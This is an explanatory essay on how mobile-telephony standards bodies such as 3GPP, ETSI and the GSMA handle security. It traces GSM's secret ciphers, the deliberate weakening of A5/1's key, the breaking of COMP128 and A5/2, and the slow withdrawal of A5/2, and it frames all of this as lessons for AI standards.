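# How international standards bodies handle security, and the lessons for AI standards

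## How a standards body makes a security decision

Mobile phone networks run on consensus standards, which are technical documents that a standards body adopts when no important participant sustains an objection, usually after rounds of comment. They specify the messages that a phone and a network exchange, as well as security measures such as how the network checks that a phone belongs to a subscriber and which cipher encrypts a call between the phone and the mast. Work on GSM, the second-generation (2G) mobile standard, began in Europe in 1982. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) took it over in 1989, and since 1998 a partnership of regional standards organisations, 3GPP, has written the specifications for 3G, 4G and 5G. Some of the protections in these standards were weak or secret from the start, and removing them took years.

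Companies and governments now write standards for AI models by a similar process. Some concern security, which means protecting a model, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and its inputs from theft, tampering and manipulation. Others concern safety, which means keeping a model from causing harm through its behaviour or misuse. In the EU they include harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests. Products that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the matching law. The mobile standards bodies have made security decisions, good and bad, for some forty years, and much of the paperwork is public.

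### The bodies and who pays for them

ETSI's members are companies, universities, research bodies and governments, and they pay fees based on their size. Under ETSI's *Contribution classes*, a university pays €2,100 a year and a company with more than €8 billion in relevant turnover pays €162,450. The fee also determines a member's voting weight, which is 3 for the university and 29 for the company. According to ETSI's *Annual Report 2024*, members contributed €19.5 million that year, well over half of the institute's income.

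3GPP is not a legal entity. Seven bodies run it: ETSI in Europe, ATIS in the United States, CCSA in China, TTA in Korea, TSDSI in India, and ARIB and TTC in Japan. A company joins through one of them, and a group with subsidiaries in several regions can hold several memberships. Qualcomm employees, writing in PYMNTS (2024), counted 848 memberships in September 2023 but only about 550 companies. The seven bodies manage the budget, and each company pays for its own delegates. Companies that join through ETSI also pay a fee for face-to-face meetings, which ranges from €900 for up to three attendances to €221,700 for more than 900. Attending regularly is expensive, but the large equipment makers can afford it.

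A 3GPP working group named SA3 handles security. Ericsson, Nokia, Huawei, Qualcomm, Apple, Samsung, several operators and the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, all submitted papers to its November 2024 meeting. The chair comes from a member company. Noamen Ben Henda of Ericsson won the post in 2019, and Suresh Nair of Nokia held it in 2022. According to StandICT.eu's *3GPP TSG SA WG3*, a subgroup writes the requirements for lawful interception, so the working group that protects calls also provides for the state to listen to them.

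SA3 leaves cipher design to ETSI's Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE), whose members the ETSI Board selects. Under ETSI's *Terms of Reference Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE)*, the body that commissions an algorithm sets the requirements, including whether the result will be open or confidential. SAGE specified every standardised algorithm specific to 3GPP in 3G, 4G and 5G, according to ETSI's *SAGE Activity Report 2023*. The report lists an Ericsson employee as SAGE's chair.

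Two other bodies have a role after 3GPP writes a specification. The GSMA is the trade association of mobile operators. Its chair in 2025, Gopal Vittal, came from the Indian operator Bharti Airtel. The association gets its money from membership fees and trade shows, especially its annual congress in Barcelona. It can advise operators and pass on reports of flaws, but it cannot change the specification. The Global Certification Forum, which operators, phone makers and test companies fund through fees, decides which tests a phone must pass to earn the forum's certificate.

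### Who can block a decision

3GPP's *Working Procedures* (2025) define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. When agreement fails, the chair can call a vote. A proposal needs 71% of the votes cast to pass, excluding abstentions, so just over 29% can block it. One corporate group may cast up to sixteen votes, at most eight of them through any one regional body. A group that used all sixteen could defeat a proposal alone in any ballot of 55 votes or fewer.

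The chair can also take a middle course and declare a "working agreement" when a small minority keeps objecting to an approach that a large majority supports. Work then proceeds on the majority's approach. Opponents can force a vote at a later meeting, and if fewer than 71% support the agreement, the group must reverse every change based on it.

Most blocked proposals never reach a ballot. 3GPP's *Tdoc List* (2024), the record of documents and decisions from SA3's November 2024 meeting, has several examples. The BSI proposed that the documents behind equipment tests include a description of a threat to the 5G authentication server. Nokia, Ericsson and Huawei had concerns, the meeting reached no agreement, and the proposal lapsed. The minutes don't include the reasons for these concerns, which may have been sound, but all three firms sell the equipment that such tests examine. Ericsson also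 submitted change requests for an extra identity check between networks. The minutes record one outright disagreement, from Huawei, and the group did not pursue the requests.

The need for consensus can also lead a standards body to leave a question open. Another 3GPP group had asked SA3 what a phone should do when it fails to encrypt the subscriber's identity, which 5G phones normally hide. China Mobile's delegate wanted to keep the connection even with security issues, while Qualcomm's suggested that the phone stop using 5G. The chair proposed to answer that SA3 could not agree to reduce privacy and that the specification would not prescribe how the phone recovers, which left that decision to phone makers.

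If a country's regulations require a particular option, 3GPP must include it, and under the Working Procedures the technical groups should not debate whether to do so. A government can therefore get a weaker option into the standard by legislating for it, without having to persuade SA3.

### One fix, from report to phone

Suppose a university researcher finds a message in the 5G specification that phones act on before checking that the network is genuine. The remedy is to add a sentence requiring phones to check first.

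A researcher who finds a flaw must decide where to report it. According to *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD)* (Compans and Zugenmaier, 2022), a flaw in one company's product goes to that company, a flaw in a specification to the body that wrote it, and a flaw that affects the whole industry to the GSMA. All these schemes practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes after an agreed time. The schemes are fairly new, and 3GPP announced its first formal process of this kind in April 2018 (3GPP, 2018). The GSMA's scheme received 63 reports between 2017 and early September 2022, and its average time to close a case fell from 93 days to about 47. Closing a case does not necessarily mean the flaw is fixed. In one case on Compans and Zugenmaier's slides, a weakness in how networks page phones, 3GPP had changed the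 5G procedure but was still investigating a fix for 4G.

The next step is a change request, the formal proposal to correct or amend a specification. As an outsider, the researcher can present the finding to a panel of 3GPP experts but cannot submit the correction, so a member company must do it. SA3 then discusses the request in an open meeting, where any member can delay it by asking for more time or different wording, or by maintaining an objection. If the change affects another group's specification, SA3 has to write to that group and wait for its next meeting.

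Once SA3 agrees to the request, it goes to a plenary, the larger meeting that approves the work of several groups. Plenaries take place in March, June, September and December, so a request that misses one is delayed by about three months. Under 3GPP's *21.900v20.0.0*, the plenary should approve, reject or postpone each request as a whole. After approval, support staff edit the text and publish a new version. The seven regional bodies then turn the specification into their own standards.

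The release a change enters matters because 3GPP issues its specifications in numbered releases and freezes each one, after which it accepts corrections but no new features. At an SA3 meeting in October 2025, support staff told delegates that Release 19 was frozen and that they could not open new work items in it (3GPP, 2025). A company that wants the fix in older releases needs a separate change request for each one, and opponents can object to each request.

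Chip makers then have to write the change into the code that runs a phone's radio, and phone makers have to build it into their models. Either can hold the change until the next product cycle. GSMA's *Security Assurance and Certification* (2023) estimates that writing a mobile standard takes 12 to 24 months and product development takes 12 to 18 months, with five years or more in total before an operator launches a service. Those figures are for whole new standards, and a one-sentence correction should take less time. The same paper gives network equipment a working life of five to ten years, often longer, so equipment with the flaw can stay in use for years after the standard is corrected.

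A conformance test checks, usually before sale, that a product does what the standard requires. For phones, 3GPP writes the tests, equipment companies must build them into their test systems, and the Global Certification Forum decides when phones must pass them to get its certificate. Until then, a phone maker could omit the new check and still sell a certified phone. The GSMA and 3GPP jointly run a separate voluntary scheme for network equipment.

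Network operators take the last step, because many security features work only if the operator switches them on. GSMA's *Security Algorithm Deployment Guidance* (2022) acknowledges that the vast majority of operators may not know of its recommendations and probably use whatever settings their suppliers ship.

### Mandatory, optional and prohibited features

A conforming product must contain every mandatory feature, may contain optional ones and must not contain prohibited ones. The GSMA guidance has examples of each. In 4G, phones and base stations must support two ciphers with 128-bit keys. A third cipher, ZUC, is optional, and 3GPP added it at the request of Chinese operators. A5/2, an old GSM cipher that gives no protection, is prohibited in phones.

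A "mandatory" cipher is usually only mandatory to support, so a phone can contain an excellent cipher that a network never selects. 4G and 5G also define a setting with no encryption, which the GSMA advises operators to prohibit except for some emergency calls and in countries that forbid encryption. Only prohibition reliably removes an old cipher from new phones. Until then, legacy compatibility, the wish to keep old equipment working, is a reason to keep the cipher. For that reason, the GSMA still recommended in 2022 that networks keep A5/1, GSM's first cipher, available but ranked below stronger ones. Keeping old ciphers creates the risk of a downgrade, in which an attacker makes a phone fall back to a weaker protection that it still supports.

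### Keys, and what they are worth

A cipher scrambles data with a key, a string of bits (ones and zeros), so that only holders of the key can read it. Someone without the key can always try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys of *n* bits. The table assumes a machine that tests a billion keys a second, a round figure for illustration.

| Effective key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
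|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 54 bits | about 18 quadrillion | 208 days |
| 64 bits | about 18 quintillion | 585 years |
| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

Effective key length is the number of bits an attacker must search, and it can be smaller than the stated key length. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so cutting the effective length from 64 bits to 54 leaves 2¹⁰ (1,024) times fewer keys, and cutting it to 40 leaves 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) times fewer.

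A designer can reduce a key's effective length in the algorithm that generates the key or in the cipher that uses it. The GSMA guidance lists COMP128-2, which some SIM cards use to produce GSM keys, as yielding only 54 bits for a cipher that takes 64; its successor, COMP128-3, yields all 64. A cipher may also process a 64-bit key in a way that leaves far fewer distinct cases to search. A customer who reads "64-bit encryption" in a brochure cannot tell whether the designer has done either.

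In an 1883 essay on military ciphers, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist in Paris, argued that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. One practical reason for this rule is that an expert who has the design can check it for weaknesses. Kerckhoffs was thinking of equipment that falls into enemy hands. A phone network has the same problem on a larger scale, because the cipher is in every handset and base station. A user whose key leaks can get a new one, but if the cipher leaks and turns out to be weak, the industry has to replace it everywhere.

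Keeping an algorithm secret puts one more obstacle in an attacker's way for a time. It also keeps out academics who would have found mistakes early, and it hides deliberate weaknesses as effectively as accidental ones. The GSMA says new mobile algorithms are now normally published, but SAGE's terms of reference still provide for confidential ones. ETSI's Director-General releases these only to those who need them and have signed an undertaking.

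### Telling flaws apart, and timing the repair

A manufacturer can patch a flaw that it introduced in its own product, but a flaw in a standard affects every product that follows the standard correctly. *CellularS2-Bench* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a systemic risk of standardisation, since a design flaw in a 3GPP specification can spread to networks worldwide. ETSI's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* page accepts reports about its standards but disclaims responsibility for equipment that others build to them.

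A security flaw can involve both the standard and how operators apply it. Researchers reported to the GSMA in 2018 that certain 4G networks accepted phones without integrity protection, the check that nobody has altered a message. The standard already required networks to refuse them, except for emergency calls, so the fault lay with the operators' configuration. 3GPP still rewrote the passage to make the requirement clearer, which suggests that the wording contributed to the problem.

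Flaws decades apart can be compared on three measures. One is whether the body's own members, a government, or outsiders found the flaw. If people outside the body find most of the flaws in its standards, either its internal review is weak or some participants knew and kept quiet, and the public record often doesn't show which.

Another measure is the time from the publication of a finding to the plenary's approval of the change request. Publication is a usable starting point because it has a date, but it can make the standards body look faster than it was, since the body may have had a private warning months earlier.

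The last is the time between a change to the standard's text and a change in devices. It is the hardest to measure, because banning a cipher in new phones does not affect phones already in use. The release of the first compliant model, the sale of the last non-compliant one and the day an operator switches off the old cipher can be many years apart.

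## 1982 to 1999: GSM's secret ciphers

GSM began as a government project. In the autumn of 1982, CEPT, the conference of Europe's postal and telephone administrations, set up the Groupe Spécial Mobile, which gave the standard its name (Audestad, *Mobile Security*). In most of Europe the telephone company was still part of the state, so a delegate who argued about encryption often worked for the same government as the intelligence service that cared about the result.

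Few people outside the group thought the work mattered much. Jan Arild Audestad worked on the standard for Norway's telecom administration, now the operator Telenor. In the *100th Anniversary Issue* (2004) of Telenor's technical journal, Telektronikk, he recalls that until 1985 few participants believed Europe could agree on a common mobile system. Engineers who ran the fixed networks expected mobile phones to remain a small service. By 1998 there were about 80 million GSM phones.

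### What the designers wanted

The analogue phones that GSM replaced had two well-known faults. According to *GSM Interception*, a 1999 review, criminals could clone a phone and make calls at its owner's expense, and eavesdroppers could pick up conversations by radio.

*GSM SECURITY* (Brookson, 1994) set out what the designers aimed for instead. Charles Brookson worked for British Telecom and was security rapporteur of the GSM MoU, the group of operators that later became the GSMA. He wrote that the radio path should be as secure as the fixed telephone network, that operators should be able to bill the right people, and that no operator should be able to compromise another's security. The protections had to be cheap, and they could not noticeably delay a call, use more radio bandwidth or increase transmission errors. Brookson thought that leaked keys, insecure billing systems and corruption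 were greater threats than anything more sophisticated.

The requirement to be "as secure as a fixed line" is hard to turn into a key length. A fixed line normally has no encryption and is private because an eavesdropper has to get to the wire or the exchange. Nobody can say how many key bits would give the same protection, so delegates who wanted 128 bits and delegates who wanted 48 could both claim to have met it. GSM also encrypted calls only on the radio link. Beyond the base station they crossed the operator's network unencrypted, and the police could tap them there like any other call.

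Each GSM SIM card holds a secret key, and the subscriber's home operator keeps a copy. When a phone tries to connect, the network sends it a random number. The SIM uses this number and the secret key to compute a response and a temporary key for encrypting the call. The network compares the response with the one the home operator calculated. It then gives the phone a temporary identity, so that an eavesdropper cannot easily track the subscriber.

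In the standard, A3 produces the response, A8 produces the temporary key, and A5 is the cipher that encrypts the call with that key. Every phone and base station needed the same A5, or a phone from one country would not have worked in another. Each operator could choose its own A3 and A8, because only its SIM cards and authentication centre run them. When a subscriber travels, the home operator sends the foreign network ready-made sets of random number, response and key, so the foreign network never learns the secret or those algorithms.

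This was an improvement. Even the researchers who broke part of the system in 1998 agreed with the phone companies that cloning was a far more remote threat for GSM than for analogue phones (Markoff, *Researchers Crack Code In Cell Phones*, The New York Times, 1998).

### The bargain over A5/1

France, Sweden and the UK each proposed a design for A5. Racal Research, a British firm, assessed all three in its confidential *GSM System Security Study* (1988). The French candidate used a 64-bit key, so the stated key length was probably settled by June 1988. The GSM group approved the cipher, later known as A5/1, in 1988 or 1989.

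The best-known account of how the key got its length is Færaas's *Sources* (2014), published in the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten that January. It reports what four participants remembered a quarter of a century later. One of them, Audestad, said the experts had first proposed 128 bits, on the premise that this would be secure for 15 years. He said the British were not very interested in strong encryption and after a few years protested against the proposed level. *How GCHQ kept the world's cellphones insecure* (2014), a blog post that quotes the interviews in English, reports his recollection that the British asked for a 48-bit key, which greatly surprised him and his colleagues. West Germany objected because it wanted to keep East Germany from listening. According to Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK*, the two sides compromised on a 64-bit key with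 the last ten bits fixed at zero, leaving an effective length of 54 bits.

Thomas Haug, who chaired the GSM group, said a British delegate told him the British secret services wanted weaker security so they could eavesdrop more easily. Michel Mouly said other countries were involved too, but would say only that they were not in Western Europe. World Text's *GSM. Insecure by Political Design* quotes a participant who argued against going down to 54 bits, lost the support of the others and was still angry about it.

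The 54-bit compromise was 6 bits above the British figure and 74 below the experts' figure. At a billion keys a second, searching every 48-bit key would take about three days, and searching every 54-bit key would take 64 times as long.

The interviews record memories more than two decades old, and they came out a few months after Edward Snowden's leaks had put phone surveillance on the front pages. Haug's statement about the secret services is also second-hand. But *A5* (1994), a message the Cambridge cryptographer Ross Anderson sent to an internet discussion group, supports some of the story. It reports a "terrific row" between NATO's signals agencies in the mid-1980s, in which the Germans wanted strong encryption because of their long border with the Eastern bloc and the other countries did not. Anderson did not name his informants, so this is hearsay too, but he wrote it twenty years before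 the interviews and it matches them on the German position. The ten zeros are not in doubt, since researchers found them in 1998.

The industry gave a different reason. In 2000 a joint working party of GSM's security committee and the operators' association, chaired by Brookson, asked for a stronger cipher. The working party said in 3GPP's *Report to SMG Plenary* (now in SA3's files as S3-000304) that A5/1 had an effective key length below 64 bits because it dated from a time "when stronger algorithms were not exportable". The paper contains nothing about 48 bits, the British or the West Germans.

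Both explanations could be true. Western governments controlled exports of encryption largely so that their intelligence services could keep reading foreign traffic, so export officials may have set the same limit that a spy agency wanted. Computing adds that strict export controls would have kept phones with 128-bit encryption out of the Eastern European market.

But the export explanation has a weakness. According to ETSI's *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996), the designers made A5/1 specifically for the operators that had signed the MoU by then, which were European. Within four years the industry needed another cipher because it could not freely export A5/1, even with the ten zeros in its key.

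*Vulnerability by Design in Mobile Network Security* (Jøsang, Miralabé and Dallot, 2015) also concludes that European governments had GSM weakened deliberately, but names law enforcement as the beneficiary. This seems less likely than Haug's version, because police could already tap a call inside the operator's network. A weak radio cipher mainly helps someone without access to the operator, such as a foreign intelligence service.

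### A5/2, the cipher for export

By 1992 operators in many parts of the world wanted GSM, but its export was restricted by national laws and by COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their embargoes against communist states. The MoU's policy of March 1993 allowed A5/1 in CEPT countries and in full members of COCOM. Most embargoed countries could not have GSM at all, though a few might get it with the encryption irreversibly disabled. Operators everywhere else would get a new cipher, A5/2.

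SAGE, ETSI's group of cipher experts, began work on A5/2 in November 1992 and delivered it on 31 March 1993. Delivery was originally planned for May, but the need had become more urgent. ETSI puts the budget at 15.75 person-months. Two of SAGE's seven organisations designed the cipher and the other five evaluated it.

The operators' requirements were in tension. A5/2 had to make the radio path no more vulnerable to eavesdropping than a fixed line, and export controls in several European countries had to permit its use. Before SAGE released the cipher, its members discussed it with their national authorities, and six authorities confirmed it was suitable for GSM under the export policy. ETSI's report does not name the authorities or give their criteria. An authority that would not let A5/1 leave the country may well have approved A5/2 because it was easier to break.

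ETSI never described A5/2 as weaker than A5/1. SAGE's evaluators wrote that their mathematical analysis had found no basis for a practical eavesdropping attack, and they kept the detailed results within SAGE. But a letter on Packet Storm, a security archive, quotes a 1993 article in the trade magazine Mobile Europe about a "watered down" version of the algorithm for equipment going to controlled areas.

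### COMP128 and the one-way check

An operator that did not want to develop its own A3 and A8 could use COMP128, an example algorithm that does both jobs. The German administration proposed it, and by June 1988 GSM's Algorithm Expert Group had decided to recommend it. Racal's analysts then analysed it statistically and mathematically. Like A5/1, it was confidential.

Many operators adopted the example algorithm, COMP128. According to Goldberg's *Cryptanalysis of the GSM Identification Algorithm* (1998), the abstract of a conference talk, it protected the identity key in most of the 80 million GSM phones then in use. COMP128 also put the key-length bargain into effect by filling only 54 bits of the cipher's 64-bit key and setting the rest to zero. In principle, an operator with its own A8 could have filled all 64.

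COMP128 and any algorithm that replaced it authenticated the phone to the network, but nothing in GSM authenticated the network to the phone. Brookson's list of aims largely explains this. Operators wanted protection from billing fraud, so the network had to know who was calling. Customers wanted protection from eavesdroppers, which encryption was supposed to provide. Brookson discusses outsiders who listen to the radio path, but not ones who transmit on it and pretend to be a network. Base stations were expensive exchange equipment in the 1980s, which probably made an impostor seem far-fetched. A second check would also have added messages at the start of every call, and the designers were trying to avoid delay.

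GSM's designers also had an engineering reason to put the network in control of the phone. Knut Erik Walter, who worked on GSM's signalling, writes in Telektronikk that they made the phone mainly "a slave to the network" so that equipment from several vendors could work together. The network decides, among other things, whether to encrypt a call and with which cipher. A phone that cannot tell a real network from a false one will follow that instruction from either.

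World Text attributes a related feature, the network's ability to turn off encryption without the user knowing, to political pressure on the designers. The export policy suggests a more ordinary reason for an unencrypted mode. Some countries could have GSM only with encryption disabled, and visitors' phones had to work there. But this does not explain why users did not have to be told. 3G later added a way for the phone to authenticate the network.

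### The case for secrecy

GSM's designers kept the ciphers secret, but not the speech codec, which compresses a caller's voice. They chose the codec through a contest. Jon Emil Natvig recalls in Telektronikk that each country could enter one design, which had to be working hardware. Six designs reached the laboratory stage in 1987. Seven laboratories then had listeners score recordings in their own languages. No design won outright, so the French and German teams merged theirs. The resulting specification defines the codec down to the individual bit, and public-domain code now implements it.

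The ciphers also began as national proposals, but the public never saw the entries or the test results. The MoU gave the specifications only to operators that had signed a confidentiality undertaking, and they could pass them to equipment makers on the same terms.

One reason for this was that secrecy gave attackers an extra obstacle. Another was that publication lets academics announce attacks of only theoretical interest, which can alarm customers needlessly. SA3, the 3GPP security group, listed both points in *Criteria for cryptographic algorithm design process* (1999), although it favoured publication. Export control was a third reason, since a government cannot easily embargo a published cipher.

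Some of the official arguments contradicted each other. Anderson wrote in 1994 that during a dispute the year before over selling GSM phones to the Middle East, officials had said A5 was too good for Saddam Hussein. By June 1994, he wrote, they were saying it was too weak to disclose, because discussing it might harm export sales. Either way, the conclusion was that nobody should publish the cipher.

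### How the secrets came out

The first leak came in June 1994. Simon Shepherd of Bradford University was due to present an attack on A5 at a meeting of the Institution of Electrical Engineers in London on 3 June. According to Anderson, the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ stopped the talk at the last minute. Two weeks later Anderson posted an outline of the cipher, based on documents he had received anonymously. He hoped this would get the embargo on Shepherd's paper lifted.

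The outline had gaps, but Anderson estimated from it that the effective key length was at most 40 bits. If he was right, the cipher's structure had weakened it more than the ten key bits that negotiators had set to zero. A5/1 had been in commercial service for about two years, and the industry kept using it. Racal's confidential 1988 study also became public in early 1997, on Cryptome, a website for leaked documents.

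COMP128 was the next algorithm to be broken. Marc Briceno, who ran a small group called the Smartcard Developer Association, worked out the secret algorithms used in SIM cards and took them to two cryptographers at Berkeley, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner. Goldberg and Wagner found a flaw in COMP128 within a day, according to American Banker's *Smart Cards*. It allowed someone holding a SIM card to extract its secret key and so clone the phone. The three announced the result on 13 April 1998, together with their discovery of the ten zeros.

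Companies replied that the danger was small, which was reasonable for the time being. The attack took almost ten hours of electronic probing. The North American GSM Alliance said no GSM handset had been cloned since the technology came to market in 1992. William Barr, president of the Smart Card Forum, an industry group, noted that the attack damaged one phone rather than the whole network and that cards were cheap to reissue. Wagner himself wrote in *TIME Magazine on GSM cell phone crack* (1998), a message to a cryptography mailing list, that it was "a bit premature" to conclude that anyone could do the same over the air.

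None of these replies defended the secrecy. Operators had cared most about fraud, and for years they had relied on COMP128 to prevent it, though it had a flaw that two outsiders found in a day. Wagner told American Banker that they could not have broken the code so quickly if its design had been publicly scrutinized, presumably because reviewers would have caught the flaw before deployment.

Briceno said he could think of no reason for the ten zeros except deliberate weakening, and Phil Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, which was promoting a rival to GSM, agreed. Stewart Baker, a former lawyer for the US National Security Agency, said there might be other reasons. If the Aftenposten interviews are accurate, several of GSM's designers could have settled the question that week. For a decade, confidentiality had hidden both this weakness in COMP128, which some of its designers knew about, and a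 mistake they had apparently missed.

Briceno's group then reconstructed the A5 ciphers. Briceno and Goldberg explain in *Global System for Mobile Communications*, the abstract of a talk at Stanford, that they had to reverse engineer the algorithms because nobody had published them outside the MoU. Once outsiders could study A5/2, they soon found it weak. According to *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm*, a blog post based on old meeting reports, cryptographers already expected in a 1999 paper that an attacker could break it in real time. The post dates the design of A5/2 to the late 1980s, but ETSI's own record of 1992 and 1993 is better evidence.

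Six years earlier, SAGE's evaluators had found no basis for a practical attack on A5/2. They may have missed what the outsiders saw, had a narrow idea of what was practical, or known that A5/2 was weak but been unable to say so in a report that ETSI would publish. Their detailed evaluation would show which, but it was for SAGE's internal use only.

The reconstruction of A5/1 came out in May 1999. That December, the Israeli cryptographers Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir described how a PC with large hard drives could break a call's encryption in less than a second, as McCullagh reported in the Wired article *Cell Phone Crypto Penetrated* (1999). The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, pointed out that breaking a cipher is much easier than intercepting a call over the air and then decoding it.

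Biryukov and Shamir exploited flaws in the design of A5/1, and their result did not depend on the ten zeros. Audestad claims in The Local's *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* that 128-bit encryption would have been uncrackable even today. Given those flaws, that might have been true, but only with a better cipher than A5/1.

The GSM Association had replaced COMP128 with another example algorithm at the start of 1999, but removing the old one from SIM cards, and A5/2 from phones, took much longer. That summer, SA3 was deciding how to obtain ciphers for 3G. In its 1999 report, it cited GSM's history as evidence that an algorithm is very difficult to keep secret when so many products contain it. It added that trust is "seriously hurt" if someone then finds and publishes a flaw. SA3 recommended that SAGE design the 3G algorithms, that experts evaluate them, and that 3GPP then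 publish them. An appendix lists a cipher that SAGE had recently designed for GSM's new data service. That cipher stayed secret, and its weakness came to light only in 2021.

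## 1999 to 2009: removing a broken cipher

By the end of 1999 outsiders had reconstructed A5/2, the weaker of GSM's two ciphers, and broken it. The standard still required new phones to include it. 3GPP ended that requirement for its newest release in December 2004, but did not forbid the cipher in phones built to older releases until September 2007.

Harald Welte, who develops open-source software for mobile networks, found no published history of the withdrawal, so he went through dozens of meeting reports to write one. The results are the blog post *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm in GSM* and a more detailed timeline, Osmocom's *Withdrawal of A5/2 algorithim support*. Many of the papers from SA3, 3GPP's security group, are also public. They mostly confirm Welte's dates, but they complicate the story.

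### One key for every cipher

The 1999 attack on A5/2 required the eavesdropper to know part of a call's content in advance. Most published attacks on the GSM ciphers had the same requirement, according to *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (Barkan, Biham and Keller, 2008). The three Israeli cryptographers had presented an earlier version at a conference in August 2003. Their method required no such knowledge and found an A5/2 key in less than a second on a personal computer.

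This made a known problem worse for customers of networks that used A5/2. The paper's other finding affected customers of other networks. A GSM phone uses the same temporary key from its SIM whether the network selects A5/1, A5/2 or A5/3, a new cipher that came out in 2002. An attacker who made a phone fall back to A5/2 could therefore recover the key and use it to decrypt calls that the phone had encrypted with A5/1, including calls recorded earlier.

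Barkan and colleagues showed that the attacks worked even against networks that used only A5/1 or A5/3, as long as the phone supported A5/2. An operator therefore could not protect its customers by choosing a better cipher.

The industry did little about the 1999 paper but responded to the 2003 one, probably because the later attack threatened customers of operators that were active in standards work. Until then, the people at risk had been customers of operators that used A5/2, some of which took no part in that work. The 2003 attack extended the risk to customers of Vodafone and Orange, whose staff sat in SA3. Money was also at stake, because the 2003 paper described how an attacker could make calls at a victim's expense. When the security group of the GSMA, the operators' association, listed the consequences of doing nothing, it put fraud first, billing second and eavesdropping third.

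In public, the GSMA was calmer. The journalist John Walko (2003) reported on 3 September that the association had confirmed the flaw but said exploiting it would be expensive and complicated.

Some of SA3's members already knew that the shared key was a problem. Vodafone's *Cipher key separation for A/Gb security enhancements* (2003), written for SA3's July meeting a month before the conference, proposed giving each cipher its own key. Vodafone credited the idea to France Telecom and presented it as an improvement on an earlier Ericsson proposal. These companies had either noticed the weakness themselves or heard what would be presented at the conference. The flaw had been in the design since the early 1990s, but the proposals to repair it came only in 2003.

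### Separate the keys, or drop the cipher

Barkan and colleagues recommended a separate key for each cipher, so that someone who broke a weak cipher would learn nothing about calls protected by a strong one. The GSMA's security group at first agreed. Its *Liaison Statement to 3GPP SA3 on introduction of A5/3 in GSM handsets*, written in late September 2003, called separate keys a priority and asked for them to be introduced with A5/3, if possible before the end of 2004.

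SA3 took up the matter in October. According to 3GPP's *Draft Report of SA3#30* (2003), Ericsson proposed deriving a different key for each cipher. Other delegates objected that an attacker might make the phone go back to the old method by making it appear that the network did not support the new one. Vodafone and Orange proposed that the home operator mark the random number it sends to the phone to show which ciphers the phone may use with the resulting key. Siemens considered this the only proposal that gave the required security, and SA3 adopted it as a working assumption.

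The scheme relied on the foreign network being able to tell the home operator securely which ciphers it supported. The mark also took up part of the 128-bit random number, leaving 80 bits random, so SA3 asked SAGE, ETSI's cipher experts, whether this was safe. SAGE answered in November that even 64 random bits would be acceptable, according to 3GPP's *Draft Report of meeting #31*.

By then the GSMA was asking companies about a wider list of remedies, including removing A5/2 from phones, giving more operators access to A5/1, checking subscribers' identities more often, and letting users choose which ciphers their phones would support. A joint group of the GSMA and SA3 examined the options.

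In May 2004 the GSMA's security group proposed removing A5/2 from all phones and base stations by the end of 2005, on the grounds that any remedy requiring changes to phones and networks would take considerably longer (GSMA, *A5/2 withdrawal from handsets*, 2004). Operators would replace A5/2 with A5/1, which export controls had previously prevented them from getting. The GSMA reported that talks on this had concluded and that it could now make A5/1 more widely available, so the original reason for having A5/2 had gone.

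The proposal was optimistic in assuming that operators needed only "a minor software upgrade", which they could include in routine work, and that manufacturers would have no difficulty. It also stated that nobody had published an attack on A5/1, although Biryukov and Shamir had done so in December 1999. The GSMA said that the majority of the world's GSM operators used A5/2. SA3's reply, 3GPP's *LS on removal of A5/2 from handsets* (2004), repeats much of the GSMA's text but changes "the majority" to "some". Charles Brookson, who chaired the GSMA group, was the contact person for both documents.

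SA3 agreed to the removal and asked four other 3GPP groups to change the specifications for Release 6, the version then in preparation. Phones built to Release 6 would have to support A5/1, A5/3 and the unencrypted mode. SA3 left the base stations to the GSMA because it considered them a matter for operators.

In July 2004 SA3 postponed separate keys to Release 7, according to Orange and Nokia's *Key separation mechanism in GSM/GPRS* (2004), in which the two companies tried to revive the subject. Orange tried again in November with a paper that SA3 had no time to discuss, and resubmitted it in February 2005.

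Orange's *Adoption of key separation for GSM/GPRS in the short term* (2004) called the removal of A5/2 "useful but insufficient". A5/1 would then become the weakest cipher in the phone, and attackers would get better at breaking it. Because A5/3 used the same key, the new cipher would be "almost useless", even for operators that had paid to install it. Orange argued every solution required new phones, so the sooner phones with separate keys went on sale, the more people they would protect. Its preferred scheme was optional for operators, so early adopters would benefit without waiting for the rest.

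SA3 asked SAGE for an opinion. ETSI SAGE's *Response on key separation for GSM/GPRS encryption algorithms* (2005) supported part of Orange's case. SAGE called A5/1 "rather vulnerable" to eavesdropping and knew of no attack on A5/3 better than trying every key. But it did not think anyone could break A5/1 fast enough to steal calls, and it doubted that going through A5/1 was the easiest way to eavesdrop on an A5/3 call. A5/3's key was only 64 bits long, or effectively 54 where the SIM still set ten bits to zero, so an attacker might try every key instead. SAGE left the decision to SA3.

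According to 3GPP's minutes, the GSMA's group had changed its mind by the February 2005 meeting and now considered removing A5/2 a sufficient short-term measure. SA3 decided to wait for the results of a study. A draft of 3GPP's *Access Security Review* (2005), which appears to be that study, followed in November. In Welte's opinion, the draft proves that the working group understood the threats and that "nobody wanted to hear them".

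SA3's caution had some basis. 3GPP's *Draft Report of SA3 meeting #36* (2005) mentions a GSMA consultation in which operators' average estimate was that proposed security improvements to GSM would take about three years to put in place. The GSMA had chosen removal because it expected that to be quicker, but removal took about as long. If SA3 had pursued both from 2004, phones with separate keys might have gone on sale around the time that A5/2 disappeared from new phones. But the improvements could also have been delayed, as every other step in this period was.

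### Changing the text

The table lists the changes to the rules on A5/2 in phones that went to a plenary. It is based on 3GPP's record of change requests for the GSM security specification and a companion record for its predecessor.

| Plenary | Proposed change | Releases | Outcome |
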